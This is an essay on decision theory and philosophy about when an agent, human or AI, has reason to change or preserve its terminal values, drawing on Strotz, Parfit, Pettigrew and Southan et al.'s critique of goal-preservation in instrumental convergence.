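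Hidden changes can sometimes be useful. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that an unobservable contract can't serve as a commitment if everyone knows both that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating an agent and that the agent and the person who hired him have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thinks these conditions typically fail. When they do, a contract meant only to motivate the agent or share risk may also commit him. *Unobserved Delegation* also describes cases in which hidden delegation helps, depending partly on whether the game may be repeated and how likely others are to observe the arrangement.

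Others may be able to observe an agent's values without reading its code. Miller and colleagues note that people often reveal their values through what they do, even when they try to hide them. An AI could mislead observers by acting against its own interests, but it would set those interests back each time.

### After the first change

A change that serves an agent's original values can lead to a later change that doesn't. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI that form an alliance. To trust each other, both adopt a utility function that gives half its weight to each product. Suppose each AI working alone would have made 100 of its own product, and together they expect to make 150 of each. The change is then worth making by both of their original functions.

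Then they meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its values. Suppose war would leave them with 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks, while surrender would lead to 400 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By their current utility function, war is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 and surrender is worth 0.5 × 400 = 200, so they surrender. The AI that once cared only about paperclips now wants to get rid of them, and each step was an improvement by the values it held at the time.

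Theorem 16 doesn't rule this out, because it covers only agents whose changes don't affect how the world treats them. As a precaution, Miller and colleagues suggest that when the paperclip AI first changes its values, it should also add a massive penalty for any later change that would be worse by its original function. It would then refuse to surrender, since war would leave 40 paperclips and surrender would leave none. But adding the penalty must not make its new interest in thumbtacks easy to remove, or its ally will have less reason to trust it.

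In a very competitive world, an agent might give up nearly all the weight it places on its original goals. Miller and colleagues imagine many AIs with the same technology competing for the resources they need to survive. Each day they meet in pairs and play a game in which they can cooperate reliably only by showing each other suitable values. An AI that gives more weight to values that influence its partners gets more resources, and one that falls slightly behind dies. Unless the AIs can agree to limit this competition, the weight on their other goals shrinks towards zero. An AI may still be right to change its values this way, judged by its original utility function, because it will make more paperclips if it survives with a slight interest in them than if it remains a paperclip maximiser and dies.

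More competition has the opposite effect in Fershtman and Judd's model. As the number of firms grows, their managers' goals approach pure profit. In our example, the bonus falls from 2.4 with two firms to about 1.07 with ten and 0.12 with a hundred. With many firms, the profit on each unit is close to zero, so an owner has little to gain by making her rivals produce less. In Miller and colleagues' world, by contrast, an AI's survival depends on what each partner sees in it. So competition alone doesn't determine whether agents will abandon their goals.

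### Aims that work better indirectly

The exceptions involving commitment all need a second agent, but a person can also have a reason to change his aims when he is alone. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick described what he called the fundamental paradox of hedonism, that people who aim too hard at pleasure get less of it. He thought the effect was slight for passive pleasures of the senses but important for active ones. Before a game, a player usually wants the excitement of the contest and doesn't care who wins, but to enjoy it fully he generally has to develop a temporary desire to win.

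Suppose a player gets 10 units of pleasure from a game if he cares about winning and 4 if he keeps checking whether he is having fun. If pleasure is his only terminal value, he should try to make himself care about winning, at least until the game is over.

This can happen for two reasons. A nervous archer might hit the target more often if she thinks about her posture than if she thinks about the prize. The same shots would win the prize whatever she was thinking about, but she can't make them while thinking about the prize. She is bad at maximising her own utility function, so the policy she follows when she aims at the prize isn't the best available. The game player's problem would remain even if he were perfectly skilled. He could copy every movement of an eager competitor and still enjoy himself less, because caring about the result is part of what makes the game fun. His values affect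 his pleasure directly, which violates premise 5.

Sidgwick's remedy was to put the aim of pleasure out of sight some of the time, which may require only a change of attention. Winning is still a means for the player if he would stop once the games no longer gave him pleasure, but it has become a terminal value if he would keep playing for the sake of winning.

Derek Parfit developed the point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He discusses the theory that each person should aim for whatever would make his own life go best, and imagines a writer, Kate, whose strongest desire is to write good books. She works so hard that she becomes exhausted and depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she would work less only if she cared much less about her books, and then her work would bore her. If her work gives her 10 units of happiness and exhaustion takes away 4, she has 6.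 With a weaker desire she would avoid the exhaustion but have only 2, so she is better off with the desire that makes her overwork.

A theory of this kind can be self-effacing, in Parfit's term, meaning it implies that people should believe a different theory. Suppose people benefit greatly when others trust them, and can be trustworthy only if they believe it rational to keep promises at their own expense. Under the self-interest theory, they should then acquire that belief, even though the theory implies that it is false. Parfit doesn't think this refutes the theory, since it may still be right about what makes a life go well. Likewise, an agent can have good reason, by its utility function, to replace that function, and the original can still be the correct standard for judging whether the replacement was a good idea.

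### Acting as if one had the other goal

In many of these cases, an agent could get the same benefit without changing its values. The paperclip AI could leave a deposit worth 5 paperclips with someone Alice trusts, who would keep it if the AI broke its word. Cheating her would then bring in 10 − 5 = 5 actual paperclips, so the AI would reward her even though it still cared only about paperclips.

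The owner in the first example could also sign a binding contract to make 6 units. Her rival would then make 3, and she would earn 18, as she did with the bonus. Fershtman and Judd accept that such a contract works as well as a new goal when firms know the state of the market. It may even be better for both firms, since two firms that can bind themselves to a fixed output could settle on 4 units each and earn 16 apiece instead of 11.52.

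But a fixed output is a poor commitment if the market is uncertain. Suppose the 12 in the profit formula is equally likely to be 6 or 18, and the managers learn which before they choose how much to make.

| First firm's arrangement | Profit if it is 6 | Profit if it is 18 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager maximises profit | 4 | 36 | 20 |
| Contract to make 6 units | 0 | 36 | 18 |
| Manager has a visible bonus of 3 | 4 | 40 | 22 |

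The manager with the bonus makes 4 units in the small market and 8 in the large one. A contract specifying both figures would work equally well, but an owner can write one only if she can list the possible situations in advance and check which has occurred. A manager with a new goal can respond to situations that nobody thought of.

An agent might not need a contract if it could act as if it had the other goal. Bostrom gives an example from evidential decision theory, under which an agent considers what its choice would be evidence of. Such an agent might adopt an altruistic goal because this would be evidence that similar agents elsewhere had done the same and would therefore treat it well. Bostrom notes that it might get an equivalent result by choosing at each moment to act as if it had that goal.

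This is difficult to carry out. Suppose the first owner has no contract or bonus scheme but convinces her rival that she will make 6 units, so the rival decides to make 3. If the first owner still cares only about profit, her best output is now (12 − 3)/2 = 4.5 units, which earns 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25 instead of 18. A rival who understands this won't believe her, and both firms will go back to making 4 units.

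Parfit describes a traveller with the same problem. His car has broken down in the desert, and he promises a passing driver a reward if she takes him home. He can't lie convincingly, and both of them know that he never does what will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying her will be worse for him, so she leaves him in the desert. He could be rescued if he cared about keeping his word for its own sake, or if he cared only about himself but reliably carried out plans that had been good for him to make.

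*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* compares two explanations of why a survivor pays a cent to Omega, who rescued him from the desert. One is that he gives some weight to Omega's interests. The other is that he cares only about himself but follows a decision theory that gets people out of the desert. Both predict that he will pay, but the essay favors the second because that explanation doesn't assume he values Omega's welfare for its own sake.

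An agent can therefore keep its values if others care only about what it will do and it can make its actions predictable in some other way, such as a deposit, a contract or a habit of carrying out its plans. These methods won't satisfy a villain who scans for the values themselves, free any memory, or give the game player the pleasure of really wanting to win.

Acting as if one had a goal isn't quite the same as having it, even where acting that way is enough for now. If Alice retires and nobody else is watching, an AI that values keeping its word will still reward her for her last delivery, but one that kept its promises only to get future deliveries will not. She therefore has a reason to insist on a real change of values before she delivers that last load of wire.

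## How to decide when one's values are expected to change

In the cases so far, an agent could keep its values by leaving them alone. People often can't. A young man may expect age, a new job or a drug to change what he wants unless he tries to prevent it, and sometimes even if he does.

If his actions are all that matter, the core inequality applies to him as well, so he has a reason to prevent the change if he can do so without giving up too much. But he also needs to know what to do when he can't prevent it, and whether only his present values should count.

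### Preferences that reverse as time passes

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, argued that people who make the best possible plan today will generally abandon it later if they are free to reconsider, even if everything turns out as expected. He attributed this to how they discount the future.

Suppose a man multiplies the value of any reward by 1/(1 + delay), where delay is the number of days he has to wait. He can have a reward worth 10 on day 10 or one worth 15 on day 12.

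| Seen from | 10 on day 10 | 15 on day 12 | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | 15/13 ≈ 1.15 | Waiting for the 15 |
| Day 7 | 10/4 = 2.5 | 15/6 = 2.5 | Neither |
| Day 10 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/3 = 5 | Taking the 10 |

On day 0, waiting twelve days seems to a person little worse than waiting ten. On day 10, he is choosing between now and two days from now, and he changes his mind.

This wouldn't happen if he discounted at a constant rate. If each day of delay multiplied the value by 0.9, the 15 would always be worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 15 = 12.15 in day-10 terms, so he would always prefer it. If each day multiplied the value by 0.8, the 15 would be worth 9.6, and he would always prefer the 10. Strotz proved that when the discount depends only on the delay, a constant rate is the only one that guarantees people will stick to their plans. Two dates must keep the same relative importance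 as they draw nearer, so each extra day has to shrink the value by the same factor. Everitt and colleagues' agents discount this way, and Hibbard made it a condition of his proof.

Whether the man's terminal values change between day 0 and day 10 depends on how we describe them. He follows the same rule of favouring what comes soon throughout. But his ranking of two fully described outcomes reverses although he has learned nothing new, and earlier we counted that as a change. Strotz wrote that such a man is "a different person with a new discount function". *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) instead treats Strotz's theory as a way of explaining preference changes away. Either way, the man on day 0 has to plan for the fact that he will choose differently later.

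### Planning around a later self

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) distinguishes two kinds of agent with preferences like these. A naive agent assumes its future self will value things as it does now, while a sophisticated agent predicts its future choices correctly. The naive agent makes much the same mistake as Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent, which expected to follow its present plan however it modified itself.

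If the man is naive, he plans to wait for the 15 but then takes the 10. Strotz calls such people spendthrifts. They resolve to start saving next month, then make the same resolution when next month comes.

If he foresees the reversal, he may be able to bind himself to wait, which Strotz calls precommitment. On day 0 he would accept a binding arrangement even if it reduced the later reward from 15 to 12, because 12/13 ≈ 0.92 is still more than 0.91. He could also arrange a penalty for taking the 10. On day 10 the immediate 10 will be worth 5 more to him than the delayed 15, so any immediate penalty above 5 will stop him, and he will never have to pay it. Strotz had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest.

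Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people don't bind themselves more often, and he suggested that they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have. If there is a 0.3 chance that the payment on day 12 won't be made, committing to it is worth only 0.7 × 1.15 ≈ 0.81 on day 0, so the man should stay free to take the 10.

If he can't bind himself, he can still choose the best plan that he will actually carry out. Strotz calls this consistent planning. Suppose that to collect the 15 he would need to buy a ticket on day 0, at a cost of 0.1. If he is naive, he will buy the ticket and then take the 10, which leaves him with 0.91 − 0.1 = 0.81 by his values on day 0. A consistent planner knows he won't use the ticket, so he doesn't buy it and keeps the 0.91.

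In these examples, the man's preferences shift whatever he does. In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond described a potential addict whose own choice causes the shift. This man would most like to try a drug and then stop, but if he starts, he will become addicted and no longer want to stop. Suppose that by his present values, trying the drug and stopping is worth 2, never starting is worth 0, and addiction is worth −10.

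| How he decides | What happens | Value to him now |
|---|---|---|
| Naively, planning to stop | He becomes addicted | −10 |
| By consistent planning | He never starts | 0 |
| By precommitment | He tries the drug and has to stop | 2, minus the cost of the arrangement |

A consistent planner refuses the drug even though he would most like to take it and then stop, because he wouldn't stop once he had started. He would accept a loss of up to 2 for a reliable way of making himself stop. The addict he would become might prefer to carry on, but by his present values, that change in preference is part of what makes starting bad.

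### Paying two fees to end up where one began

Someone whose preferences change can also lose money in a way that looks irrational. In an example from *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018), a woman has a ticket for the musical *In the Heights*. In the morning she would rather see *Hamilton*, so she pays a trader $5 to swap tickets. In the afternoon she changes her mind and pays another $5 to swap back. She now has the ticket she started with and $10 less. By both her morning and her afternoon preferences, she would have been better off not trading.

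The collector who traded a coin for a stamp at forty and traded back at sixty lost two dollars in the same way. Anybody with the reversing preferences that Strotz described can lose this way too. Suppose the man who discounts by 1/(1 + delay) is due to receive 10 bars of chocolate on day 10 and 10 more on day 12, and each bar is worth 1 to him on the day he gets it.

1. On day 0, a trader offers him 6 extra bars on day 12 for 5 of those due on day 10. He accepts, because 6/13 ≈ 0.46 is more than 5/11 ≈ 0.45. He is now due 5 bars and 16 bars.
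2. On day 10, the trader offers him 4 bars immediately for 9 of those due on day 12. He accepts, because 4 is more than 9/3 = 3.

He ends up with 9 bars on day 10 and 7 on day 12, fewer on both days than if he had refused both offers.

Pettigrew says that the philosopher Arif Ahmed and many economists take this kind of exploitation as proof of irrationality. If they are right, there is a new argument for never changing one's terminal values. The argument wouldn't have to assume that present values are the correct standard, because the agent ends up worse off by both its earlier and its later values.

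But the trader makes money only if the agent fails to look ahead. A woman who knows that she will change her mind also knows that the morning trade will leave her with *In the Heights* and $10 poorer, so she refuses it. If in the morning she values *Hamilton* at over $5 more than *In the Heights*, she could instead ask the trader to make the first swap final. Either way, she can avoid the loss even though her preferences change during the day.

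An agent that foresees a change in its values can still lose out if its earlier and later selves fail to cooperate. Suppose a man of thirty supports one political party and knows that at sixty he will support its rival. At each age he can give $1,000 to the party he then supports, and he values that help more than the money. At thirty he donates, because his older self will donate to the rival either way. At sixty he donates too. If the donations cancel out, he has spent $2,000 for nothing, and at both ages he would have preferred to make neither donation. Two neighbours who supported opposite parties could waste their money in the same way, and we wouldn't call either of them irrational.

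The philosopher David Christensen made a similar comparison in 1991 about changing beliefs. A "Dutch book" is a set of bets that someone finds acceptable individually but that together are certain to lose money. Suppose a husband thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7, while his wife thinks it is 0.3. A bookmaker sells the husband a slip for $6 that pays $10 if it rains, and buys an identical slip from the wife for $4. The payouts cancel, so the couple lose $2 whatever the weather. This shows only that they disagree. Christensen objected that when a bookmaker does the same to one person on two different days, it likewise shows only that the person's earlier and later beliefs differ.

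Forgetting makes everyone vulnerable to such a scheme. A woman who is almost certain that she had toast this morning expects to be much less certain in a year. A bookmaker could sell her a bet that she had toast and buy it back for less next year. Yet forgetting a breakfast isn't obviously irrational.

The losses are still harmful despite the comparison, so the couple should talk before they bet. If an agent can't plan around its future preferences, the fees are a practical reason to keep those preferences steady.

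Pettigrew adds that there may be no better set of preferences for the theatregoer to have. If she had wanted *In the Heights* all day, the trader would have got nothing from her. But with those preferences, if a friend had offered her either ticket for free in the morning, with no chance to swap later, she would have chosen *In the Heights*, which her actual morning preferences rank lower. We can evaluate beliefs by using one fixed utility function to measure how well a person's bets turn out, but Pettigrew points out that no such fixed standard exists when the preferences themselves change.

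Some changes of taste also do no damage. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which naive and sophisticated people choose the same plan, one that someone with unchanging tastes could also have chosen. People who meet these conditions don't revise their plans, so they are less exposed to Dutch books.

### Gandhi, one per cent at a time

A change in values is harder to guard against when it comes in small steps. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. Gandhi accepts, because he would still be a pacifist in practice and could save lives by giving the money to charity. Then someone offers him another million for another pill.

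Alexander supposes that the original Gandhi might be willing to go down to 95 per cent of his pacifism and no further. But the 95 per cent Gandhi, not the original, decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he is comfortable going down to 90.

Suppose, for illustration, that every Gandhi considers a fall of n percentage points from his own present level as bad as losing n²/10 million dollars. For the original Gandhi, the first pill brings in $1 million and does only $0.1 million of harm. He gains most by taking five pills, which bring in $5 million and do $2.5 million of harm, a net gain of $2.5 million. A sixth would bring in another $1 million but add $1.1 million of harm, so he would refuse it. But the 95 per cent Gandhi measures the harm from his own level. To him the sixth pill does only $0.1 million of harm, as the first did to the original, so he takes it.

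If this continues for a hundred pills, the series is worth 100 − 1,000 = −900 to the original Gandhi. The 50 per cent Gandhi would also reject the remaining fifty pills as a package, since they are worth 50 − 250 = −200 to him, but he still takes the next one. Each pill is worth taking by the values Gandhi has when he takes it, provided he assumes that he can stop there. This doesn't make the whole series worth taking, because he judges each pill with a different utility function and without considering the pills that follow.

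A series of choices can go wrong even if the person's values stay the same. *Dynamic Choice* (Andreou, 2025) describes the general problem as one where each choice seems well suited to the person's concerns, but the choices together serve them badly. A smoker can truthfully tell himself every evening that one more cigarette will make almost no difference to his health. Gandhi has the further difficulty that his values will have changed slightly by the time he has to keep to the limit he set.

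If the original Gandhi expects each of his successors to look only at the next pill, he should treat the first pill as the start of the whole series and refuse it. This is consistent planning, but he forgoes the 2.5 he could have gained by stopping at five. Alexander suggests a "Schelling fence", a dividing line that Gandhi commits himself to defend. He might swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The 95 per cent Gandhi could gain 2.5 from another five pills, so he will stop if he values the possessions at more than that. They have to be things he will still care about at 95 per cent, so a treasured book on non-violence might be a risky choice.

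Alexander finds the same pattern in playing a computer game late at night. At midnight, another ten minutes seems worth a little lost sleep, and at ten past, another ten seems worth it too. The player's preferences shift as time passes, as they did with the pills. If he decides early in the evening to stop at midnight, he can later treat the choice as one between stopping then and probably playing until dawn. That choice is easier to get right than one between midnight and ten past.

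### Who has authority over the future

Penalties, binding contracts and fences let a person overrule his later self. Judged by his present values, this may be what he should do, though his later self could object to not being consulted.

Economists usually want to respect a consumer's own choices, but at the end of his paper Strotz asked at which date the consumer's wishes should be decisive. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income from an estate and is always the next to die. Each head of the family can try to tie up the money for his favourites, and the next may want to undo it. Strotz thought that respecting "the consumer's" wishes had no clear meaning in such a case.

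He did suggest trusting people's plans for periods that don't begin too soon. With a discount of 1/(1 + delay), a man's weights for days 730 and 732 differ by only about 0.3 per cent, so he can divide his money between them without favouring either much. This deals with impatience, but it doesn't help when his ideals change, as they do in an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*.

A young Russian nobleman, called Pyotr in Pettigrew's retelling, will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and wants the peasants to have the land, but he has seen other young socialists lose their ideals with age. So he signs a document that will transfer the land to the peasants when his father dies, and arranges that only his wife, Anna, can cancel it. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. Years later, after he has lost his ideals, his father dies and he asks Anna to cancel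 the document.

Signing was the right choice by young Pyotr's values. Whether Anna should keep her promise is a separate question. Parfit thinks she should, which is puzzling, because the person who receives a promise can normally release the one who made it. Parfit argues that the older Pyotr can't release her because he is, in a morally important sense, a different person from the one she made the promise to.

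The main difficulty is that this explanation also weakens the young man's claim. If the older Pyotr is a different person, it isn't clear why the younger one may give away an inheritance that the older one would otherwise receive. Parfit's view also makes the connection between the two a matter of degree, so there is no obvious age at which Pyotr loses the right to release his wife. The socialist's generosity also makes it easy to side with him, but the argument for judging by present values would equally support a greedy young heir who feared becoming generous and signed a document to keep the land from the peasants.

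### Giving weight to past and future values

Pettigrew would let all of a person's selves count in the decision. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes the person deciding as a kind of collective, made up of selves with different values. Pettigrew came to the problem through his own long indecision about whether to adopt a child, since he knew that becoming a parent might change what he valued.

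On this view, the value of an outcome is a weighted average of the utilities that the person's past, present and future selves assign to it. The person then maximises expected utility as usual, using his present beliefs. The standard argument is the special case in which the present self gets all the weight.

In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri has to choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She values having some freedom at work, which suits conservation better. But she knows that police training tends to make people value conformity, so if she joins the police she will probably come to like it. The utilities he gives her are these:

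| Career | Past self | Present self | Future self in that career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 | 6 |

By her present values alone, she should choose conservation, which is worth 6 to her, over the police career, which is worth 2. If all three selves count equally, the police career is worth (2 + 2 + 18)/3 ≈ 7.3, and she should choose that. The two careers tie when her future self in the police has a weight of a quarter, since 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 18 = 6.

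This requires the 18 to be on the same scale as the 2 and the 6. Otherwise a change of units could reverse the result, as with the paperclips and thumbtacks. Pettigrew discusses several ways to put the values of different selves on one scale. His theory depends on at least one of them working, but an agent that judges by its present values alone doesn't need any of them.

Equal weights also make it too attractive to give up one's values. Suppose a woman living under an oppressive government can spend her life resisting it or learn to approve of it. If she resists, the modest improvement she achieves is worth 4 to each of her past, present and future selves. If she adapts, the unchanged society is worth 3 to her past and present selves but 7 to her future self, who has come to like it. Adapting averages (3 + 3 + 7)/3 ≈ 4.3, so equal weights imply that she should learn to approve of the oppression.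 Pettigrew calls such conclusions "monstrous". She would be replacing her goal with one that is easier to satisfy, as the hedonistic chess player did.

An agent can't avoid the problem by always deferring to the self who will live with the result, because the choice may determine what that self values. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who is considering writing a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, which the book would have met, and will wish she had written it.

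Pettigrew therefore suggests giving more weight to selves whose relevant values are closer to one's present ones. Past selves can count too, particularly if the present self benefits from sacrifices they made. Suppose a physics student pays her fees with money she made sacrifices to save when she dreamed of recording an album. On this view, her old ambition may still deserve some weight, though she no longer has it.

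A person who favours his present self in this way will change the weights as he gets older, because a different self will be the present one. His preferences may switch as a result, which could let a trader charge him two fees. This is partly why it matters to Pettigrew that being exploitable doesn't make someone irrational.

The main difficulty is still how to set the weights. Another of Pettigrew's examples is Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do it now but knows that he will want to keep the money when he retires. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should make the commitment, because his values in retirement will be so far from his present ones. Even if the retired Fernando wanted the money more intensely, that wouldn't change the decision, because his values would then be even further from his present ones and get less weight.

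Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the rational part of the theory does not lead to this answer. It requires only that the weights add up to one, so Fernando can find weights that favour either choice. Burri then reverses the case with Fernanda, who would like to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits but knows that she will want to give that money to charity when she retires. If closeness to her present values determines the weights, Fernanda should commit the money to portraits.

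Burri thinks it would be reasonable for Fernanda to give her retired self more weight, because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this, since other considerations can affect the weights. But Fernanda has to decide which of her values are better before she can set the weights, so she can't use the weighted average to decide.

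## Whether instrumental rationality forbids giving up a goal

Pettigrew asks how much weight a person's present values should get. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that even if only an agent's present goals count, it can give one up without being instrumentally irrational.

According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them whatever they ultimately want. Bostrom's list includes survival, resources and keeping one's goals. Southan and colleagues think that keeping one's goals doesn't belong on it.

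The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines someone as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Southan and colleagues call this means-rationality and contrast it with ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. An ends-rational agent might drop a goal after finding a good reason to. But Bostrom also holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so Southan and colleagues ask only what means-rationality requires.

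### Ronya and the cake

In their example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she reconsiders this goal and decides to abandon it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake, and she declines.

On Monday Ronya had the goal of eating cake, but nobody had offered her any, so she hadn't failed at it. On Tuesday she turned cake down, but by then eating it was no longer her goal. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never failed to take a required means to a goal she had at the time, and they call this the timing problem.

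They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so keeping it is usually rational. They deny only that means-rationality requires it. They don't predict that AIs will abandon their goals, and they don't claim that an agent gains anything by doing so. In an online discussion of the paper, Southan calls its target narrow, since an agent may have other reasons to keep its goals.

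Some of those other reasons might explain why Gandhi's refusal of the pill seems so clearly right. If he believes that murder is wrong, he has a moral reason not to turn himself into a murderer. If his life goes better when his values are consistent, he also has a self-interested reason to refuse. But Bostrom's thesis is meant to cover machines that may have no moral beliefs and no well-being, so its defenders can't rely on either reason.

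Southan admits that cake isn't the best example. Most people want cake on Tuesday only if they still feel like it then. That goal is conditional, like the woman's plan to leave her house to her brother if he outlives her, so Ronya may lose nothing she wanted on Monday when she loses her taste for cake. Suppose instead that she wants to deliver medicine to a village on Tuesday. She presumably wants the villagers to have it even if she no longer cares about them by then, so deciding on Monday to stop caring looks much more like a mistake. The timing problem has the same structure in both cases, so if the argument works for the cake, it should work for the medicine too.

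### Two readings of the rule about means

Philosophers often express means-rationality as a rule that if you intend an end and believe some means is necessary for it, you ought to intend the means. Rippon, in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, explains that such a rule is ambiguous, because "ought" can apply to different parts of the sentence:

- **Narrow scope:** if you intend the end and believe the means is necessary, then you ought to intend the means.
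- **Wide scope:** you ought to see to it that, if you intend the end and believe the means is necessary, you intend the means.

Suppose a man intends to poison his neighbour and believes he has to buy arsenic to do it. On the narrow reading, he ought to buy arsenic. This seems wrong, because he shouldn't be able to give himself a reason to buy poison just by deciding to murder someone. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem. We could avoid it by saying that people have reason to take the means to an end only if they ought to have that end. But then, as Rippon points out, we couldn't explain what is rational about a clever person's pursuit of a bad end.

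On the wide reading, the rule forbids only the combination of intending the murder, believing that arsenic is necessary for it, and not intending to buy arsenic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, someone in this state can comply by intending the means, dropping the end, or giving up the belief that the means is necessary. The poisoner can therefore comply by dropping the murder. One objection to the wide reading is that these options don't seem equally rational. A student who needs to study to pass an exam shouldn't comply by persuading himself that studying is unnecessary.

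Ronya's case is easiest to defend on the wide reading, because giving up a goal is one way to comply. If she drops her goal all at once on Monday night, she never has the goal while rejecting a means to it.

The narrow reading doesn't allow this way out. On that reading, as long as Ronya intends to eat cake on Tuesday and believes she will do so only if she keeps her goal, she ought to intend to keep it. To defend her, Southan and colleagues have to deny that keeping a goal is one of the means the rule requires.

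They may also need to deny this on the wide reading if an agent loses its goal some time after deciding to give it up.

### Marian's wall

In a case adapted from the paper, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She has a button that will preserve this goal. She knows that if she doesn't press it on the first day, she will no longer want a blue wall on the second and won't finish. She spends the first day painting and never presses the button, and the next day she leaves the wall half painted.

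The obvious reply to the timing problem is that Marian is already irrational on the first day, when she makes the choice, so it doesn't matter that she no longer has the goal on the second. On the first day she still has the goal, believes that pressing the button is necessary for it, and decides not to press, which is the combination the wide reading forbids. She could have escaped it by dropping the goal immediately, but she didn't, since she went on painting. On the narrow reading, she ought to have pressed the button.

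Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to deprive itself of means it will need later. Marian would be irrational to give away her brushes on the first day while still planning to use them on the second. But they make an exception when what she will lack is the goal itself. When the wall is left unfinished, finishing it will no longer be her goal, so she never fails at a goal she still has.

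This answer makes irrationality depend on failing at a goal, but either can occur without the other. If Marian pressed the button, bought enough paint, and lost the wall to a flood, she would have failed through bad luck. If she threw away her brushes and a neighbour happened to bring new ones, she would have succeeded, but throwing hers away would still have been irrational. Her mistake would have been to reject a means she believed she needed, which she could do before anything had failed.

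The reason for the exception also seems to excuse too much. Suppose a dying man wants his daughter to go to university, and she can go only with the money he has saved for her. If he burns the money today, she won't be able to go, but by then he will be dead and have no goals. Like an agent who abandons a goal, he would no longer have the goal when it fails, yet burning the money would plainly be irrational. Southan and colleagues could answer that their exception covers only abandoned goals, and that he never abandons his. But then the timing of the failure doesn't justify the exception, and they need another reason to treat abandoned goals differently.

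The timing problem also assumes that if Ronya is irrational, there must be a moment at which she is. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment during it. Someone who wants to write a book might spend each day on something slightly more pressing and never write it, although no single day's delay made any real difference. This example doesn't prove that Ronya is irrational, because the writer wants to finish the book throughout, while Ronya gives up her goal. But if Tenenbaum is right, we can't show that she is rational just by checking each moment separately.

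### The goal and the agent's goal

Southan and colleagues also answer what they call the goal-first objection, which holds that whether the goal is achieved matters more than who has it when it fails. If Ronya keeps her goal, she will eat the cake and there will be no failures. If she abandons it, she will turn down the cake and there will be one failure. Judged by the goal she has on Monday, she should keep it.

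Southan replies that the number is 0 either way. Ronya fails to achieve the goal, but not while it is her goal, because she gives it up before the friend offers the cake. On this view, means-rationality concerns how agents pursue the goals they have, and it doesn't require anyone to pursue a goal that nobody has any more.

Southan also doubts that a goal deserves protection just because it is terminal. Suppose Ally wants to treat everyone's interests as her own, Egon wants to satisfy only his own interests, and an AI wants to destroy buildings. Southan is right that anyone who thinks they should all protect their goals needs to explain why, but the standard argument does provide an explanation. The AI now wants buildings destroyed, and it will destroy fewer of them if it loses this goal.

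A more serious worry is that Ronya may not have had a goal at all if she didn't mind on Monday whether she would eat cake on Tuesday. Suppose an employee says that her goal is to finish a report by Friday, but that she would be just as happy if, on Thursday, she stopped wanting to finish it. Her boss might reasonably doubt that finishing it was ever her goal. Wanting something to happen tomorrow ordinarily includes a tendency to choose actions today that will bring it about. Abandoning the goal is one of the actions a person could choose today, so the same tendency should lead her to avoid it.

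Southan defines a goal more broadly, partly because a superintelligence may not care about things the way people do. On this definition, a goal is an end that an agent intends to bring about, and a terminal goal is one that it pursues for its own sake. Intentions are easy to drop. A man who intends to see a film tonight can change his mind without making a mistake. But when he does, he usually wants to do something else more, or no longer wants to see the film. Ronya's case is puzzling because neither needs to be true of her on Monday night.

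### Which values score the future

Everitt and colleagues describe a realistic agent, which scores each future day by the values it has now, and a hedonistic agent, which scores each day by the values it will have on that day.

Suppose an AI that wants paperclips can make 10 of them today in either of two ways. One leaves its values alone, and it will make 10 more paperclips tomorrow. The other makes it want cakes instead, and tomorrow it will bake 12 cakes and make no paperclips. Each product is worth 1 to an agent that wants it. The table compares four ways for the AI to judge its options:

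| What the AI counts | Keep its goal | Switch to cakes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both days, by today's values | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 | Keep |
| Each day, by that day's values | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 12 = 22 | Switch |
| Today only | 10 | 10 | Either |
| Failures at goals it has at the time | 0 | 0 | Either |

The result in the second row depends on an arbitrary choice of units, as it did with thumbtacks.

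Southan rejects two interpretations that some readers have given the paper, one in which the agent judges by its later values and one in which it ignores the future. Southan isn't arguing that Ronya will be more satisfied without her goal, and she can think about Tuesday as carefully as she likes. The last row of the table is closer to Southan's view, because an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail at any goal it then has.

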